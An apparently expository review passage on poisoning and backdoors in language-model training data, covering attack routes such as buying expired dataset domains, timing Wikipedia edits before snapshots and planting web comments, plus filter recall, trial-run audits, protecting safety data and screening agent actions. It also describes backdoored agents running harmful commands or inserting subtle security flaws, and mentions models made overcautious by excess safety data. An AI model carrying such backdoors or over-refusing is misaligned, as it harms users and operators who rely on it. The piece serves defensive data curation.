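Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive data early in training, because models tend to forget text that appears only then. This requires little change if the developer already plans to save the most carefully selected data for the end. But the evidence comes from 1-billion-parameter models and concerns memorized text, not backdoors. The closest evidence for backdoors comes from fine-tuning, where Souly and colleagues found that Llama mostly lost a backdoor when all the poisoned data came first.

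The end of pretraining deserves particular attention. Developers increasingly add a "midtraining" phase that gives high-quality sources more weight, and Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how this affects the persistence of poisoning. If an attacker can edit one of those sources, the planted text will appear late in training and be repeated many times.

Wei and colleagues also recommend diluting sensitive data with other text. That advice shouldn't be extended to backdoors, which clean data can strengthen.

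### How planted text enters a corpus

An outsider can't edit a developer's corpus directly, but may be able to change the web pages it comes from. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this, one of which uses expired domain names. Some datasets, mostly of captioned images, are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the content separately. If a listed site's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and supply different content to later downloaders. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The researchers bought some expired domains from such lists and observed more than 800 dataset downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out this attack.

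The other way is to edit Wikipedia just before one of its public snapshots is taken. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the edit stays in that snapshot permanently.

Cryptographic hashes can prevent the first attack. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. The dataset's maintainer publishes the hashes, and downloaders reject files that don't match. But harmless changes, such as resizing an image, also cause a mismatch. About 183 million LAION-400M images had changed by August 2022, and none of the changed sites the team checked appeared malicious. Hashes also can't detect poison that was already present when the maintainer collected the data. For Wikipedia, the team suggests taking snapshots of articles in random order, or delaying new edits so that moderators have time to undo bad ones.

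Many websites also accept comments from strangers. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates the share of crawled pages through which a planted comment could reach a training corpus:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Here 3.4% of pages had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of simulated comments, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for format, language and quality. Removing duplicate documents made no difference. At these rates, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the corpus.

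The estimate may be too high because some sites block spam in ways that a saved page doesn't reveal. The comments were only about 38 words long, far shorter than Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents, so 250 comments might not be enough for a backdoor. Attackers couldn't use advertisements to poison the data, because their text doesn't appear in the version of a page that Common Crawl saves.

Deliberately misleading text has already entered public corpora. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) studied three tools that opponents of AI deploy against web crawlers. Two generate endless pages to waste a crawler's time, and the third supplies text and code with deliberate errors. The paper found 564 distinct documents from such tools in Common Crawl and one page in FineWeb. These documents were not designed as backdoors, but they show that backdoor text could enter corpora the same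 way.

Curators should take the same care with fine-tuning data. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can lead coding agents to run malicious code.

### Why filters need to catch nearly everything

If *n* poisoned documents reach a filter and it catches a share *r* of them, then

documents left = *n* × (1 − *r*)

A filter's recall is the share of poisoned documents it catches. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents, so a curator might aim to leave no more than 100 in the data. That would require a recall of 96% if the data contained 2,500 poisoned documents and 99.98% if it contained 500,000, the smallest and largest numbers that Hu and colleagues used.

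Such high recall is difficult when poison resembles ordinary writing. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents were plain prose, and one of their triggers was ordinary text, which left little for a filter to detect. Existing filters also respond more to form than to content. In Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' study, 66.5% of the code samples from the error-producing tool had invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, yet 93.6% of the tool's code passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0% of real code. A small change in punctuation raised the share of the endless pages that passed from 16.4% to 91.9%.

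A stricter filter deletes more clean text. Suppose a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly removes 0.1% of clean ones. In a corpus of a billion documents, 2,500 of them poisoned, it would remove 2,475 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones. The clean ones would probably include many unusual documents, some of them valuable because they are unusual.

An imperfect filter is still useful. If it catches 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker needs 100 times as many to get the same number through. Rewriting web text with a language model, which some developers do to improve its quality, can also act as a partial filter. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed poison meant to cause gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the claims meant to change a model's opinions.

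Curators can also use information about a document's origin. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing snapshots to find recent additions. These checks would remove some useful discussion and would miss poison on an attacker's own website.

### Auditing the planned training run

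A curator can't predict from document counts alone whether a mixture will produce a backdoor. A trial run should use the planned source weights, number of epochs, batch size and learning rate, because each can affect what the model retains.

Curators can adapt the random insertions of Wei and colleagues. They add invented biographies and harmless triggered behaviours, such as a change of language, to the data for a trial training run in known numbers, and leave out similar items for comparison. They can then estimate roughly how many exposures the model needs to learn each kind of item under that training recipe. They can't use the trial to tell whether an attacker has planted something else, because they don't know what trigger to test.

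Trial runs take computing power, and scaling them down can give false reassurance. A smaller model may not retain something that the full-sized one would. Near the threshold for a backdoor, results also vary so much between random seeds that a single run in which no backdoor appears is weak evidence that the data is safe.

The curator should test the model before and after post-training. Hu and colleagues' backdoor became much stronger during fine-tuning, while the opinions that Graf and colleagues planted faded. In Graf and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model, the highest poisoning rate shifted the model's preference by 19 percentage points after pretraining, but by only 2.6 after fine-tuning.

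An audit for private text or leaked test questions should count near-copies as well as exact ones, then multiply the count by the source weight and the number of epochs. *MobileLLM-R2* removed every training document that shared a 13-gram (a run of 13 consecutive words or tokens) with a test question. Shilov and colleagues warn that this kind of matching leaves near-copies, which can inflate a model's scores.

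### Protecting rare safety examples

Deduplication and filtering can also remove safety data. Refusals often share stock sentences, which deduplication may remove as boilerplate, and a text explaining why something is dangerous may contain the words that a filter searches for. A curator can avoid this by keeping safety data in a separate source, exempting it from automatic removal and choosing how often to repeat it.

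Exact copies are better than paraphrases when the model should retain fixed wording, such as the number of an emergency line. Shilov and colleagues found that a paraphrase strengthened memory of the original text only 0.13 to 0.34 times as much as an exact copy did. For a behaviour that has to work on new requests, varied examples that explain the reasons for it are probably better. This is an inference from Kutasov and colleagues' results with Claude, because they did not compare repetition with restatement at equal exposure counts.

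Too much safety data can make a model overcautious, as Bianchi and colleagues found, so the training data should also include harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Later fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so the developer needs to test them again after each stage and may have to repeat some of the safety examples.

A source that skips the filters and gets extra repeats is also an attractive target for poisoning. Sanderson and colleagues created a backdoor by altering 90 refusals. Safety datasets are usually small enough to check by hand, and curators should do this before exempting them from other checks.

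### Checking an agent's actions

Since nobody can guarantee that a web corpus is clean, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect. Whatever the trigger is, their backdoored agent has to run a command to do harm. A developer can confine the agent to an isolated environment, give it only the permissions it needs, restrict it to approved commands, have a person confirm risky ones, or use another model to screen them. These checks are especially helpful when the trigger is ordinary text, because removing that text from users' requests would make the agent less useful.

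The checks slow the agent down, and people who have to approve many actions may stop reading them carefully. Hu and colleagues did not test these defences against their own backdoors. The checks should work better against conspicuous actions, such as downloading and running an unknown program, than against a coding agent that inserts a subtle security flaw suited to each program it edits. A list of approved commands wouldn't stop such an agent, because editing code is its job. Hu and colleagues consider this kind of agent especially worrying, though they haven't shown that poisoned pretraining data can produce one.
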